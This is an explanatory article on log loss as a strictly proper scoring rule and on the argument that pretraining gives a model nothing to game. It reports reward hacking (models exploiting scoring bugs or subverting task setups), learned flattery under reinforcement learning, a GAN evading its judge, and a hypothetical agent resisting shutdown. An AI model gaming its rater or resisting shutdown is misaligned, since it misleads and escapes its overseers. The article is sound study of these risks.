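# Cross-entropy as a proper scoring rule, and the argument that prediction loss cannot be gamed

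## Next-token prediction, log loss and what gaming a score means

Cross-entropy loss, or log loss, is what developers minimise when they first train a language model on text. At each position in a document, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. Statisticians had this formula by the early 1950s as a way to score people's probability forecasts, and they proved that a forecaster scored this way does best on average by stating the true probabilities. Some writers on AI safety also argue that training on this loss alone gives a model no way to cheat, because anything that lowers the loss is better prediction. The mathematical result is solid, but how much of this further argument it supports is disputed. Following the dispute requires knowing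 what the model outputs, how the loss is calculated from that output, and what it would mean to game a score.

### From a context to probabilities

A language model's network takes the context, which is the text before the token to be predicted, and computes one real number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin's widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) gives an example with the context "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary cut down to four words. The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that".

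Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular, so they are not yet probabilities. A function with the name softmax converts them: it raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total,

$$p(w)=\frac{e^{u_w}}{\sum_v e^{u_v}},$$

where $u_w$ is the logit of token $w$. The four exponentials come to about 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61, with a total of 7.49, and the probabilities are therefore 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens and a real context can run to tens of thousands of words, but the output has the same form. Softmax never gives any token a probability of exactly zero, though it can come very close.

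The same output can also be used to generate text. A program samples a token from the model's probabilities, appends it to the context and runs the model again on the longer text. During pretraining, the first stage of training, the model instead receives the real text up to some position and assigns probabilities to the next token. The real next token is then added to the context, whatever the model predicted. The usual term for this, given by Jurafsky and Martin, is teacher forcing. It keeps the model's own guesses out of the text on which the loss is computed.

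### How log loss grades a prediction

The loss at each position is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the text continues with "all", which the model gave 0.44, the loss is 0.82. If it continues with "that", which the model gave 0.08, the loss is 2.53. These losses are in nats because the logarithm is natural. Some authors use base 2 and report bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A model that put probability 1 on the right token would have a loss of zero, and one that spread its probability evenly over the four words would have a loss of 1.39 nats whichever of them came next. Each halving of the probability on the actual token adds 0.69 nats, so the loss grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

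The name "cross-entropy" comes from a more general formula, which compares a predicted distribution $\hat y$ with a correct one $y$:

$$L=-\sum_{w} y[w]\,\ln \hat y[w].$$

In language modelling, the "correct" distribution assigns 1 to the token that came next and 0 to every other token. The cross-entropy for a single prediction therefore reduces to $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave the token that came next. How the model divided the remaining probability among the other tokens doesn't affect the loss at that position, although it will matter at other positions where one of those tokens comes next.

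Developers average this loss over many positions and reduce the average by gradient descent. For each adjustable number in the network (a weight), an algorithm calculates how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. It then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to each logit is the stated probability minus 1 for the token that occurred, and the stated probability itself for each of the others. When "all" is the right answer, the slopes are −0.56, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08, so a downhill step raises the logit of "all" and lowers the rest. It lowers the logit of "the" most, because "the" had the highest probability among them. Applying that step directly to the logits at full size would raise the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.64 and reduce the loss from 0.82 to 0.45. Real training changes the weights instead,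 in much smaller steps. Because the same weights serve every context, a change that lowers the average loss may raise the loss on some sentences.

A fixed set of text is only a sample. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) distinguish the model distribution, which a statistician fits, from the data distribution, which generated the observations. They treat the average over a sample as a stand-in for the average over the data distribution. For a language model, the data distribution is the process that produces the scored contexts and next tokens. That process includes the people who wrote the text, the software that collected it from the web and the filters that developers applied afterwards. The "true" probability of "all" after "So long and thanks for" is therefore how often "all" follows those words in the text that the process produces,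 regardless of whether it would be a sensible or accurate thing to write there.

### A score that a forecaster can game

Log loss is a scoring rule, a formula that grades a stated probability distribution once the outcome is known. Some authors define scoring rules so that higher scores are better, while others treat the score as a penalty, as is the case with log loss. Waghmare and Ziegel remark that penalty rules ought really to be called loss functions.

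The worry that people might cheat such a formula is older than machine learning. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, described the problem at the United States Weather Bureau. A forecaster may end up "hedging" or "playing the system", because it is often easier to work out how different forecasts would affect the score than to predict the weather. *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (2026) defines hedging for probability forecasts as improving the expected score by reporting something other than what the forecaster believes. The forecaster hedges before anyone knows the outcome, so the improvement in expected score doesn't depend on luck.

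It doesn't take an odd or careless formula to make this possible. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, considers a payment that looks fair at first sight: pay the forecaster the probability that she gave to whatever happened. If she said 70% for sun and the sun shines, she gets 0.70. Now let the chances, as she correctly believes, be 0.7 for sun, 0.2 for cloud and 0.1 for rain. If she reports exactly that, her average payment is

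$$0.7\times0.7+0.2\times0.2+0.1\times0.1=0.54.$$

If she instead reports (1, 0, 0), claiming to be certain of sun, she scores 1 on the seven days in ten when the sun shines and 0 on the rest. Her average is then 0.70, much higher than with an honest report.

With true chances $p_i$ and reported probabilities $x_i$, the expected payment is $\sum_i p_i x_i$, which is an average of the true chances weighted by the report. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so the best report always puts all the probability on the most likely outcome. Neyman points out that with only two outcomes, a forecaster who thinks rain is 51% likely does best to report it as certain. A forecaster who thinks rain is 98% likely would report the same thing, so whoever is paying can't tell the two apart. Similarly, a language model scored by this rule would do best after "So long and thanks for" by putting all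 its probability on "all", and its output would no longer show that "the" is nearly as common. Statisticians call this payment the linear score, and *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) uses it as the example of a rule that is not proper, meaning that the true distribution does not always get the best expected score.

Brier's formula squares the gap between the report and the outcome for each category and adds up the squares, with low scores better. On the same three chances, the honest report averages 0.46 and the claim of certainty averages 0.60, so the trick that beat the linear score now gives a worse score than honesty. Brier wrote that a forecaster who hopes to beat the system by putting down only zeros and ones is fooling nobody but himself. Log loss is harsher, because the forecaster would have given probability zero to what happened on three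 days in ten, and the penalty for that is infinite. But stopping one trick is only weak evidence that no other exists, and showing that none does requires a proof that covers every possible report.

### Gaming, error and the wrong task

Gaming a score means improving it without doing better at what it is meant to measure. The forecaster who reports (1, 0, 0) under the linear score is a clear example, because she raises her expected score with a less informative report and no more knowledge of the weather. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes the same pattern in AI systems, as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. It compares this to a student who gets marks by copying a classmate's homework.

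People often use "gaming" for plain mistakes as well, but training discourages mistakes because they make the score worse, whereas it would encourage gaming, which makes the score better. For example, a model that gives "all" a probability of only 0.05, because the phrase hardly occurred in its training text, loses 3.00 nats at that position where a better model loses 0.82. Gradient descent pushes against that mistake. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) draws a similar distinction. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, saw models reach impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in its scoring code or subverting the set-up of the task. The models understood what people wanted, since they disavowed such strategies when asked.

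A model can also do well, without any trick or mistake, at a task that nobody would have chosen on reflection. Jurafsky and Martin use "The professor said that he" as one example of what a model can learn from text. If "he" is by far the most common continuation in the training text, giving it a high probability lowers the loss because the prediction is accurate. They warn that a model trained on many such sentences might come to associate professors only with men and treat people unfairly as a result. This is a serious objection to the decision to imitate this text, but not to the score as a measure of prediction.

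Whether a case counts as gaming depends on what we take the score to measure. The professor sentence is a success if log loss measures how well a model predicts text from the data distribution. But if we read a low loss as a sign that the model is fair or truthful, the same sentence fits the definition of gaming, because the model gets a good score without showing that quality. The claim that nobody can game log loss is much easier to defend under the first interpretation, but it is also a weaker claim, since a perfect predictor of text may still give poor advice.

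### Why reinforcement learning is the usual contrast

After pretraining, developers usually train the model further by reinforcement learning. The model acts, for example by writing an answer or editing a program, something rates the action, and training makes highly rated actions more likely. The rater is a stand-in for what the developers want. It may be a second model trained to imitate human preferences, or a program that runs tests on code. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), high ratings tend to go with real quality early on, but strong optimisation moves the model towards unusual outputs, which the rater rates less reliably because it saw few examples of them in its own training. If it rates them too highly, training reinforces whatever caused the error. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes a case at OpenAI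 in which a reward model gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The models OpenAI trained with it learned to mention creatures, and their outputs were then used to train further models. There is some evidence that the training method itself affects how often models exploit loopholes. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites a benchmark in which DeepSeek-V3 did so in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a sibling model trained with more reinforcement learning, in 13.9%. The survey calls the comparison suggestive, since it covers one family of models under one test protocol.

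Pretraining has no rater of this sort to mislead. A formula that involves no judgment of quality scores the model's prediction against the token already in the text, and the prediction does not change which token that is. The question is whether a model could still improve its log loss without predicting better, either under these conditions or under the looser ones that hold in practice.

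## Why log loss is lowest when the stated probabilities are true

A scoring rule is strictly proper if stating the true distribution gets a better expected score than stating any other. If another distribution can tie with the true one but none can beat it, the rule is only proper. For example, a rule that pays the same fee for every forecast is proper, but it gives a forecaster no reason to be honest. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1952 that log loss is strictly proper. The proof uses a few lines of algebra and one fact about logarithms.

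### Entropy plus KL divergence

With true chances $p_i$ and reported probabilities $x_i$ as before, the forecaster's expected log loss is $-\sum_i p_i\ln x_i$. Subtracting $\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$ and adding it back gives

$$-\sum_i p_i\ln x_i=\underbrace{-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i}_{\text{entropy}}+\underbrace{\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{x_i}}_{\text{KL divergence}}.$$

The entropy is the expected loss from reporting the true probabilities $p$, and it doesn't depend on the forecaster's report $x$. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the extra expected loss from reporting $x$ instead of $p$. The forecaster therefore minimizes her expected loss by choosing the report with the smallest KL divergence.

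By Gibbs' inequality, the KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the report equals the truth. The proof starts from the fact that $\ln z\le z-1$ for every positive $z$, with equality only at $z=1$. (The straight line $z-1$ touches the curve $\ln z$ at that point, and the curve bends down and away from it on both sides.) Put $z=x_i/p_i$, multiply by $p_i$ and add up over all the outcomes that can occur:

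$$\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{x_i}{p_i}\;\le\;\sum_i p_i\left(\frac{x_i}{p_i}-1\right)=\sum_i x_i-\sum_i p_i\;\le\;0.$$

The last step holds because the true chances of these outcomes add up to 1, while the reported probabilities add up to at most 1. The left-hand side is minus the KL divergence, so the KL divergence is at least zero. It is zero only if every ratio $x_i/p_i$ equals 1, which means the report is the true distribution.

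For the weather forecaster whose true chances were 0.7 for sun, 0.2 for cloud and 0.1 for rain, the numbers are as follows.

| Report (sun, cloud, rain) | Expected loss in nats | Excess over the entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 (honest) | 0.802 | 0 |
| 0.6, 0.25, 0.15 (slightly spread out) | 0.825 | 0.02 |
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 (overconfident) | 0.972 | 0.17 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 (uniform) | 1.099 | 0.30 |
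| 1, 0, 0 (certain) | infinite | infinite |

The overconfident forecaster does better than the honest one on most days. When the sun shines, she loses 0.11 nats and the honest forecaster loses 0.36. But she loses 3.00 on cloudy days, against 1.61, and 3.00 on rainy days, against 2.30, and on average these extra losses outweigh her gains. The theorem is about average loss, so she can still have the lower total over a short run of sunny days.

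If the forecaster moves a little probability $\delta$ from cloud to sun, the sunny days lower her expected loss by about $\delta\,p_{\text{sun}}/x_{\text{sun}}$ and the cloudy days raise it by about $\delta\,p_{\text{cloud}}/x_{\text{cloud}}$. When she reports the true probabilities, both ratios are 1, so she gains nothing by moving probability in either direction. Under the linear score, the same move gains $0.7\delta$ and loses $0.2\delta$ whatever she has already reported, so she does best by putting all the probability on sun.

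Since the entropy depends on what is being predicted, losses on different material are hard to compare. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, warn that such comparisons confuse how predictable the events were with how well someone predicted them. Border's lecture notes, *Convexity and incentive design*, give the example of the weatherman in the film *L.A. Story*, who is right days in advance because the weather in Los Angeles is always perfect. Meteorologists try to correct for this with skill scores, which rescale a forecaster's score against that of a simple reference forecast. Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally improper, even when the underlying scoring rule is proper. However, the benefit of misreporting becomes negligible over many forecasts for a skill score based on the Brier score.

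### The forecaster must not affect the outcome

Throughout the proof, the chances $p_i$ stay fixed while the report $x$ varies. John McCarthy made this assumption explicit in a 1956 paper, writing that neither the forecaster nor the person paying can influence the predicted event (quoted in Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025, *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*). Waghmare and Ziegel credit the paper with the first clear statement of what it means for a rule to be proper. McCarthy (1981) later recalled that the problem was how to pay a weatherman so that he would give his actual subjective probabilities.

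Forecasting tomorrow's weather doesn't affect the weather, and predicting text that somebody has already written doesn't affect the text. If a forecast could change the chances of an event, the entropy would depend on the forecast too, and a forecaster might lower their loss by making events easier to predict.

### From one token to a whole text

A language model states probabilities for one token at a time, but these also determine a probability for any whole text. By the chain rule for probabilities,

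$$x(w_1,\dots,w_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}x(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}),$$

where $w_t$ is the token at position $t$ and the bar means "given". The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the loss on the whole text is the sum of the losses on its tokens. For example, if a model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 after "So long and thanks for", and then gives "the" 0.50, it has given the pair 0.22. The two losses, 0.82 and 0.69, add up to 1.51, which is $-\ln 0.22$.

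The expected loss at each position splits into entropy and KL divergence, as before. The total excess loss on a text is the sum of the KL divergences, averaged over the contexts that the data distribution produces. None of the terms can be negative, so the total is zero only if the model states the true next-token probabilities in every context that can arise. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* that such a model also gives every whole text its true probability. Waghmare and Ziegel review a general version in which the prediction may depend on any side information, and the best predictions are again the true conditional distributions. The theorem leaves out situations whose total probability is zero, so it doesn't constrain what a model predicts in a context that never occurs.

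A model cannot lower its loss on later tokens by predicting an earlier one badly, because teacher forcing puts the real token into the next context. But the same weights serve every context, so the network may be unable to match the true probabilities in all of them. Its lowest achievable loss is then above the entropy, and the weights that achieve it are those with the smallest average KL divergence between the true and predicted distributions.

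### Attempts to beat the score

The proof covers every possible report, so no trick can achieve a lower average loss than reporting the true probabilities. The obvious tricks are still worth examining because some of them are actually good predictions.

A forecaster can hedge by spreading probability more evenly than the evidence warrants. The table shows that hedging a little raises her expected loss slightly, while hedging a lot raises it substantially. But she may also state a probability near 0.5 because she is unsure what the true chance is. If she thinks it is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, then 0.5 is her honest probability for the event, and stating it gives her the lowest expected loss given what she knows.

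A model could also give common words a high probability in every context. Suppose "the" makes up 5% of all tokens but has only a 0.1% chance of coming directly after another "the". If a model gives it 5% there, its average loss at those positions is about 0.046 nats above the minimum, even if it divides the remaining probability correctly among the other tokens. A word's overall frequency is the right probability only when the context gives no information about whether it comes next.

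A model can lower its log loss by learning surface regularities in text. British publishers often put speech in single quotation marks and American ones usually use double, so the quotation marks on a page are a clue to whether the next word will be "colour" or "color". Suppose that the two styles are equally common, and that the chance of "colour" is 0.9 on pages with single quotation marks and 0.1 on pages with double. A model that ignores the quotation marks can do no better than give each spelling a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.693 nats. A model that uses them can reduce this to 0.325. It has learned nothing about colours, but its predictions are better because the quotation marks carry 0.368 nats of information about the next word.

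A predictor can, however, get a lower loss than the true probabilities on a finite sample. Suppose a forecaster learns from ten past days, of which eight were sunny, two were cloudy and none was rainy. Reporting (0.8, 0.2, 0) gives an average loss of 0.500 on those days, while the true probabilities give 0.607. On future days the same report has an infinite expected loss, because it gives zero probability to rain, which will eventually come. This is overfitting, and a network that memorises its training text is an extreme case of it. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns the expected loss over the data distribution. Gneiting and Raftery note that the best-scoring report on a sample approaches the true probabilities as the sample grows. Because real samples are finite, developers need to measure the loss on text kept out of training.

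### Calibration and sharpness

A predictor with the lowest possible log loss is calibrated, but calibration is only part of what log loss measures. The test of calibration in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* is to take all the days on which a forecaster gave rain a probability of, say, 70%, and check how often it rained. She is calibrated if it rained on 70% of those days and the same holds for every other probability she gave.

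The model that didn't use the quotation marks was perfectly calibrated, because it always gave "colour" a probability of 0.5 and "colour" came up half the time. The model that gave 0.9 on one kind of page and 0.1 on the other was also calibrated, but the first model's log loss was more than twice as high.

Calibrated forecasts can still differ in sharpness, which Gneiting and Raftery define as the concentration of the predicted distributions. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, whereas calibration also depends on what happened. Their example of a calibrated forecast that isn't very sharp is one based on climate records, such as predicting Seattle's temperature on 4 July from past temperatures on that date. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) recommend judging forecasters by how sharp they can be while staying calibrated.

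Log loss rewards both calibration and sharpness. For a calibrated predictor, the expected loss equals the average entropy of its predictions. This is 0.693 for a model that always predicts 0.5 and 0.325 for one that predicts 0.9 or 0.1. A calibrated predictor can lower its loss and stay calibrated only by making its predictions more concentrated, which requires information that distinguishes one context from another. If the second model exaggerated its predictions to 0.99 and 0.01 while the true frequencies stayed at 0.9 and 0.1, its loss would rise from 0.325 to 0.470. How well calibrated trained language models are is an empirical question that the theorem doesn't answer.

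### Every proper rule comes from a convex function

Log loss is one of infinitely many strictly proper rules, all of which can be built from one simple recipe. The recipe is easiest to see with two outcomes, rain and no rain, and with scores for which higher is better. On a graph of expected score against the true chance of rain, each possible report gives a straight line, because its expected score is a weighted average of two fixed numbers, the score if it rains and the score if it doesn't. A forecaster who knows the true chance wants the report whose line is highest at that point, and the rule is proper if that report is always the true chance.

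The upper edge of a collection of straight lines is a convex curve, which means that it never bends downwards. So if a rule is proper, the expected score of honest reports forms a convex curve, and the line for each report touches the curve at that report. Conversely, any convex curve gives a proper rule if the forecaster is scored by the tangent at her report. The curve never dips below its tangents, so no other report has a higher expected score than the honest one. If the curve has no straight stretches, every other report has a strictly lower expected score.

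With any finite number of outcomes, and $G$ as the convex function, the score for report $x$ when outcome $i$ occurs is

$$S(x,i)=G(x)+G'_i(x)-\sum_j x_jG'_j(x),$$

where $G'_i$ is the slope of $G$ in the direction of $x_i$. Taking $G(x)=\sum_j x_j\ln x_j$, which is minus the entropy, gives $S=\ln x_i$, or log loss with the sign reversed. Taking $G(x)=\sum_j x_j^2$ gives $2x_i-\sum_j x_j^2$, which is equivalent to Brier's score. The gap between the convex function and the tangent is what the forecaster gives up by misreporting. It is the KL divergence for log loss and $\sum_i(p_i-x_i)^2$ for Brier's score. The linear score fails because the line for a report has the wrong slope. It crosses the curve instead of touching it, and beyond the crossing it pays more than honesty does.

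Border writes that McCarthy stated a version of this theorem in 1956 without proof. Leonard Savage developed it for finitely many outcomes in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery proved a version that also covers continuous quantities such as temperature.

Every strictly proper scoring rule gives the true probabilities the best expected score, but Waghmare and Ziegel point out that these rules can rank imperfect forecasts differently, even with unlimited data. Suppose the true probabilities of three outcomes are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, where the third is rain, and one forecast is (0.7, 0.29, 0.01) while another is (0.55, 0.30, 0.15). The first forecast is better by Brier score, with an excess over the true probabilities' score of 0.016 against 0.035. It is much worse by log loss, with an excess of 0.156 nats against 0.047, because log loss depends on the ratio of true to stated probabilities and the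 first forecast gives rain only a tenth of its true probability.

Some changes to a prediction are unambiguous improvements. *How to Evaluate Behavioral Models* (d'Eon, Greenwood and colleagues, 2023) calls one prediction a Pareto improvement on another if it moves at least one probability closer to the truth and moves none further away or past it. A Pareto improvement always lowers the expected log loss. For other changes, a lower loss means a better prediction if "better" means a smaller KL divergence, but someone with another use for the predictions may reasonably disagree about which is better.

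### Why language models use log loss

Log loss is also local, meaning that the score depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Most proper rules lack this property. The Brier score, for example, also depends on the probabilities given to the outcomes that did not occur. With three or more outcomes, log loss is essentially the only strictly proper rule that is local. Any others differ from it only by a constant factor or by amounts that the forecaster cannot affect.

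A short argument shows why, at least for smooth rules that treat all outcomes alike. Let the loss be $f(x_i)$ when outcome $i$ occurs. If honesty is optimal, moving a little probability from one outcome to another must bring no gain at the honest report, so

$$p_i f'(p_i)=p_j f'(p_j)$$

for every pair of outcomes. With at least three outcomes, $p_i$ and $p_j$ can vary separately, because the remaining outcomes take up the difference. The equation can then hold in all cases only if $p f'(p)$ is the same constant for every $p$, and the functions with that property are multiples of the logarithm plus a constant. With two outcomes, $p_j$ is always $1-p_i$, so the condition is much weaker and other rules satisfy it. Brier's score is local in that case, since the probability of rain fixes the probability of no rain.

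Locality makes log loss practical for text, because it requires only the probability of the text that somebody wrote. Brier's score on whole texts would require a sum over every possible text, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{47}$ texts of just ten tokens. Shao and colleagues, at the Chinese technology company Tencent, avoided that sum by applying other rules to each token separately, where a sum over the vocabulary is feasible. They tried Brier's score and the spherical score, which divides the probability of the actual token by the length of the vector of all the token probabilities.

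When they trained translation and summarisation models from scratch, those using log loss learned fastest and gave the best results on all three datasets. They caution that the training settings came from earlier work with log loss and may not have suited the other rules. Switching to another rule could help when a model had already been trained with log loss. They replaced log loss with Brier's score while training LLaMA-7B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, to follow instructions. Its average score on four translation tasks rose from 17.6 to 20.9 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The gain for the larger LLaMA-13B was about half as big.

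In a separate experiment on English–German translation, the researchers trained a model further with Brier's score or the spherical score. Translation quality improved, but log loss got clearly worse. All three rules have the same optimum, but the model had not reached it, and away from the optimum a change that improves one score can worsen another.

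## The case that a next-token predictor has nothing to game

The theorem about log loss identifies the predictions with the lowest expected loss. The claim that a trained language model has nothing to game needs a further argument, because it also depends on what training does to a network. "Simulators", a 2022 essay by a researcher writing as janus, presents a widely discussed version of that argument. In *The Best Way to Align an LLM*, Dearnaley (2025) uses similar reasoning to recommend that developers make models behave well by choosing the text they learn to predict, instead of using reinforcement learning.

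### Each prediction is judged by itself

Many writers on AI safety had expected advanced AI to take the form of an agent, a system that chooses actions for their results. Some results, such as gaining resources or staying switched on, help with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals might all pursue them. According to janus, if a language model were an agent that valued accurate text prediction, we would expect it to make text easier to predict when it had the chance, to improve its own abilities and to stop people from shutting it down. But janus argues that pretraining gives a model no incentive to do any of this.

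A proper scoring rule applied to one token at a time scores each prediction against the token that comes next, so the prediction's effects don't change its score. janus calls this pressure "deontological", a term from ethics, because an act is judged directly and not by its consequences. The model also generates no text during pretraining, so its predictions never become actions whose effects somebody could reward.

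For example, suppose a story has reached a point where the next word is equally likely to be "home" or "abroad". If the character goes home, the rest of the page is routine, and even a perfect predictor loses 10 nats on it. If she goes abroad, it loses 30. A model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 loses 0.69 nats on that word and an average of 20 on the rest of the page. If the model instead gives "home" 0.9 and "abroad" 0.1, its average loss on the word rises to 1.20 nats. The average for the rest of the page is still 20, because the stories are already written and half of them still go abroad, so the total loss rises by 0.51 nats. The result would be different if a program sampled the word from the model's prediction and then scored the model on a story that continued that way. The character would go home in nine stories out of ten, and the average loss on the rest of the page would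 fall from 20 nats to 12.

janus contrasts this with a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. Training rewards the first network for fooling the second. One such system, trained on anime pictures, always drew characters in poses that hid their hands, which are hard to draw convincingly. The system could avoid hands because it chose what to draw. A next-token predictor has no such choice, since it has to predict a sentence about hands whenever the training text contains one. janus suggests that a text generator trained to fool a judge might similarly steer conversations away from topics that would expose it.

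In a footnote, janus qualifies the claim that training judges each prediction by itself. In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, later predictions draw on calculations made at earlier positions. Training therefore also adjusts the earlier calculations to make them useful later, and a network of limited size may give up some accuracy at one position to gain more at another. But this lowers the total loss only by improving the predictions overall, and it gives the model no influence over which text it has to predict.

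janus also distinguishes the model from the characters in the text it generates. The comparison is with the laws of physics, which govern the movements of people with all sorts of goals without sharing any of those goals. A good predictor can generate the words of an honest adviser or a skilled liar, depending on the context, and the lies may be as harmful as a human liar's. So even if pretraining gives the network itself no reason to manipulate anyone, its output can still be manipulative.

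Critics of the essay objected that accurate prediction often isn't simulation. For example, a web page may print the hash of a password, followed by the password itself. A hash is a code that is easy to compute from a password but extremely hard to reverse. The page's author had the password first, so a model couldn't predict it by retracing the author's steps. It would have to reverse the hash, which the author never did. This counts against the idea that a model predicts text by simulating how it was written, but it doesn't affect the argument about gaming, which depends only on what the loss rewards.

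### Copying a distribution or searching for errors

Dearnaley describes reinforcement learning as a contest between a learner and a rater. The learner gets better at earning high ratings, and the rater has to make sure that only the desired behaviour earns them. If the rater overrates another behaviour that is no harder to do, the learner will almost certainly find it. Dearnaley concludes that a safe rater would need to be much smarter than the learner, and that nobody can build one for the most capable models. In a remark that Willison (2024) quotes, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had already called the reward model "just a vibe check" and warned that a language model quickly learns to game it.

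If a model takes action $a$ with probability $\pi(a)$ and the rater gives that action $r(a)$, the expected reward is $\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a)$. Like the linear score, it is highest when the model puts all its probability on the option with the highest rating. Suppose a rater gives 1.0 to correct answers and mistakenly gives 1.1 to flattering ones. A model that flatters 1% of the time averages a reward of 1.001, and one that always flatters averages 1.1. Developers often add a penalty for moving far from the pretrained model, which limits the shift toward flattery but doesn't remove the incentive.

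Log loss does not reward a model for flattering more often than its training data does. Suppose 1% of the continuations in some context are flattering. A model that gives flattery a probability of 2% has an average loss 0.003 nats above the minimum, one that gives it 50% is 0.64 nats above, and one that gives it only 0.1% is 0.014 nats above. The model minimizes its loss by matching the proportion in the data, whether that proportion is good or bad.

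Dearnaley therefore expects a model trained on data that is 99% good and 1% bad to behave well about 99% of the time, provided the model is capable enough and the situation resembles the training data. Dearnaley adds that the prompt can change the proportions, and that mode collapse, a tendency to favour the most common kinds of output, might push the figure above 99%. Within those conditions, a flaw in the data produces a roughly proportionate flaw in behaviour, and nothing in training encourages the model to look for more flaws.

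But the theorem applies to each context separately, and an overall figure of 1% can hide large differences between contexts. Suppose all the bad text is about one subject, which makes up 2% of the data, and half the text on that subject is bad. A perfect predictor would then produce bad text half the time when a user raised the subject. A low rate can also add up over many steps. If each step has an independent 1% chance of being bad, a system that takes 100 steps has a 63% chance of at least one bad step. Dearnaley proposes combining unreliable systems into more reliable ones, for example by majority vote. If three models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97% of the time. Models trained on the same text are unlikely to make independent errors, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

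One commenter on the post pointed out that text planted in the training data by an attacker can have influence far out of proportion to its share of the data. Another argued that the choice between reinforcement learning and prediction matters less than the choice of examples, since a model could also learn to flatter by predicting text that developers had selected because people liked it. Dearnaley had partly anticipated this in the post, arguing that the people or programs that select the data also make mistakes, but only have to judge the material they are given. A rater in reinforcement learning has to judge whatever the learner produces, including outputs that training has pushed towards what the rater misjudges.

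The experimental support for choosing the data carefully is encouraging but narrower than the 1% claim. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak and colleagues (2023) trained models on text labelled as good or bad, so that users could later ask for the good kind. Undesirable output kept falling as training went on, and the models' abilities did not suffer much. Newer work from Maini, Goyal and colleagues prompted Dearnaley's post, and a commenter went through that work's figures for a small model. Attempts to get harmful output succeeded 44.1% of the time after standard pretraining and 28.8% after pretraining designed for safety. Ordinary safety training then cut the rates to 1.6% and 0.7%, but further training on harmless mathematics problems raised them to 38.8% and 23.0%. The models with safety pretraining had lower rates at every stage, but the mathematics training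 undid most of the improvement from ordinary safety training. These comparisons don't show whether the rate of bad behaviour matches the share of bad text.

### Whether prediction alone is enough

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that reinforcement learning may be the only way to train a system at or above human level. If so, a plan to avoid it would mean not building such systems, and calling it a solution to alignment would be misleading. His example of such a system was an AI that comes up with an original business plan, founds the company and builds it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help.

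Dearnaley replied by proposing a replacement for reinforcement learning. Developers would turn the rater into a classifier that labels behaviour "good enough" or "not good enough", apply it to a large collection of examples, and train a model to predict the labelled examples. They would then ask the model for behaviour with the "good enough" label. Dearnaley claimed this would work as well as reinforcement learning and be more predictable, because nothing would push the model outside the range of behaviour in the collection.

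Byrnes asked where the examples would come from for a business unlike anything anyone had tried. Jeff Bezos didn't learn to found Amazon from a record of millions of earlier attempts, and no founder could write down every thought that went into such a company. As a test case, Byrnes suggested a chess variant in which rooks and bishops move at most four squares, and said that superhuman play would require reinforcement learning. Another commenter answered that an old chess program with edited rules would be enough, because such programs search through possible moves without having learned to play. Byrnes accepted this and suggested a variant of Go instead. Dearnaley granted that reinforcement learning makes some things easier and that records of a founder's thinking would be impractical to collect. He proposed training AI assistants for company heads first and using them to gather data. He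 continued to argue that reinforcement learning is an unsafe way to align a model smarter than its developers.

A model could use this recipe to copy good behaviour once somebody has examples of it, but the recipe doesn't provide a way to get examples of behaviour that nobody has yet produced. Reinforcement learning produces them by trial and error. If developers used it to make the examples, any tricks that fooled the rater would be in the data, and an accurate predictor would learn to reproduce them.

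Others have reached views close to Byrnes's. Beren (2025), in *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience*, disputes the idea that better prediction leads to superintelligence. By the theorem, the best prediction after "The solution to alignment is:" is whatever people who write that phrase tend to write next. People once hoped that a large enough model would complete it with a real solution, much as predicting the token after "5 + 4 =" requires some arithmetic. Gillen, in *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, recalls thinking that language models could be useful without having goals, and so would have no goals to be misaligned. He still considers this mostly right for the models he had in mind, but he now thinks that a model capable of research would need to be somewhat goal-directed, because it would have to get round new obstacles. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* goes further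 and hypothesizes that better reasoning requires a fundamental change to pretraining.

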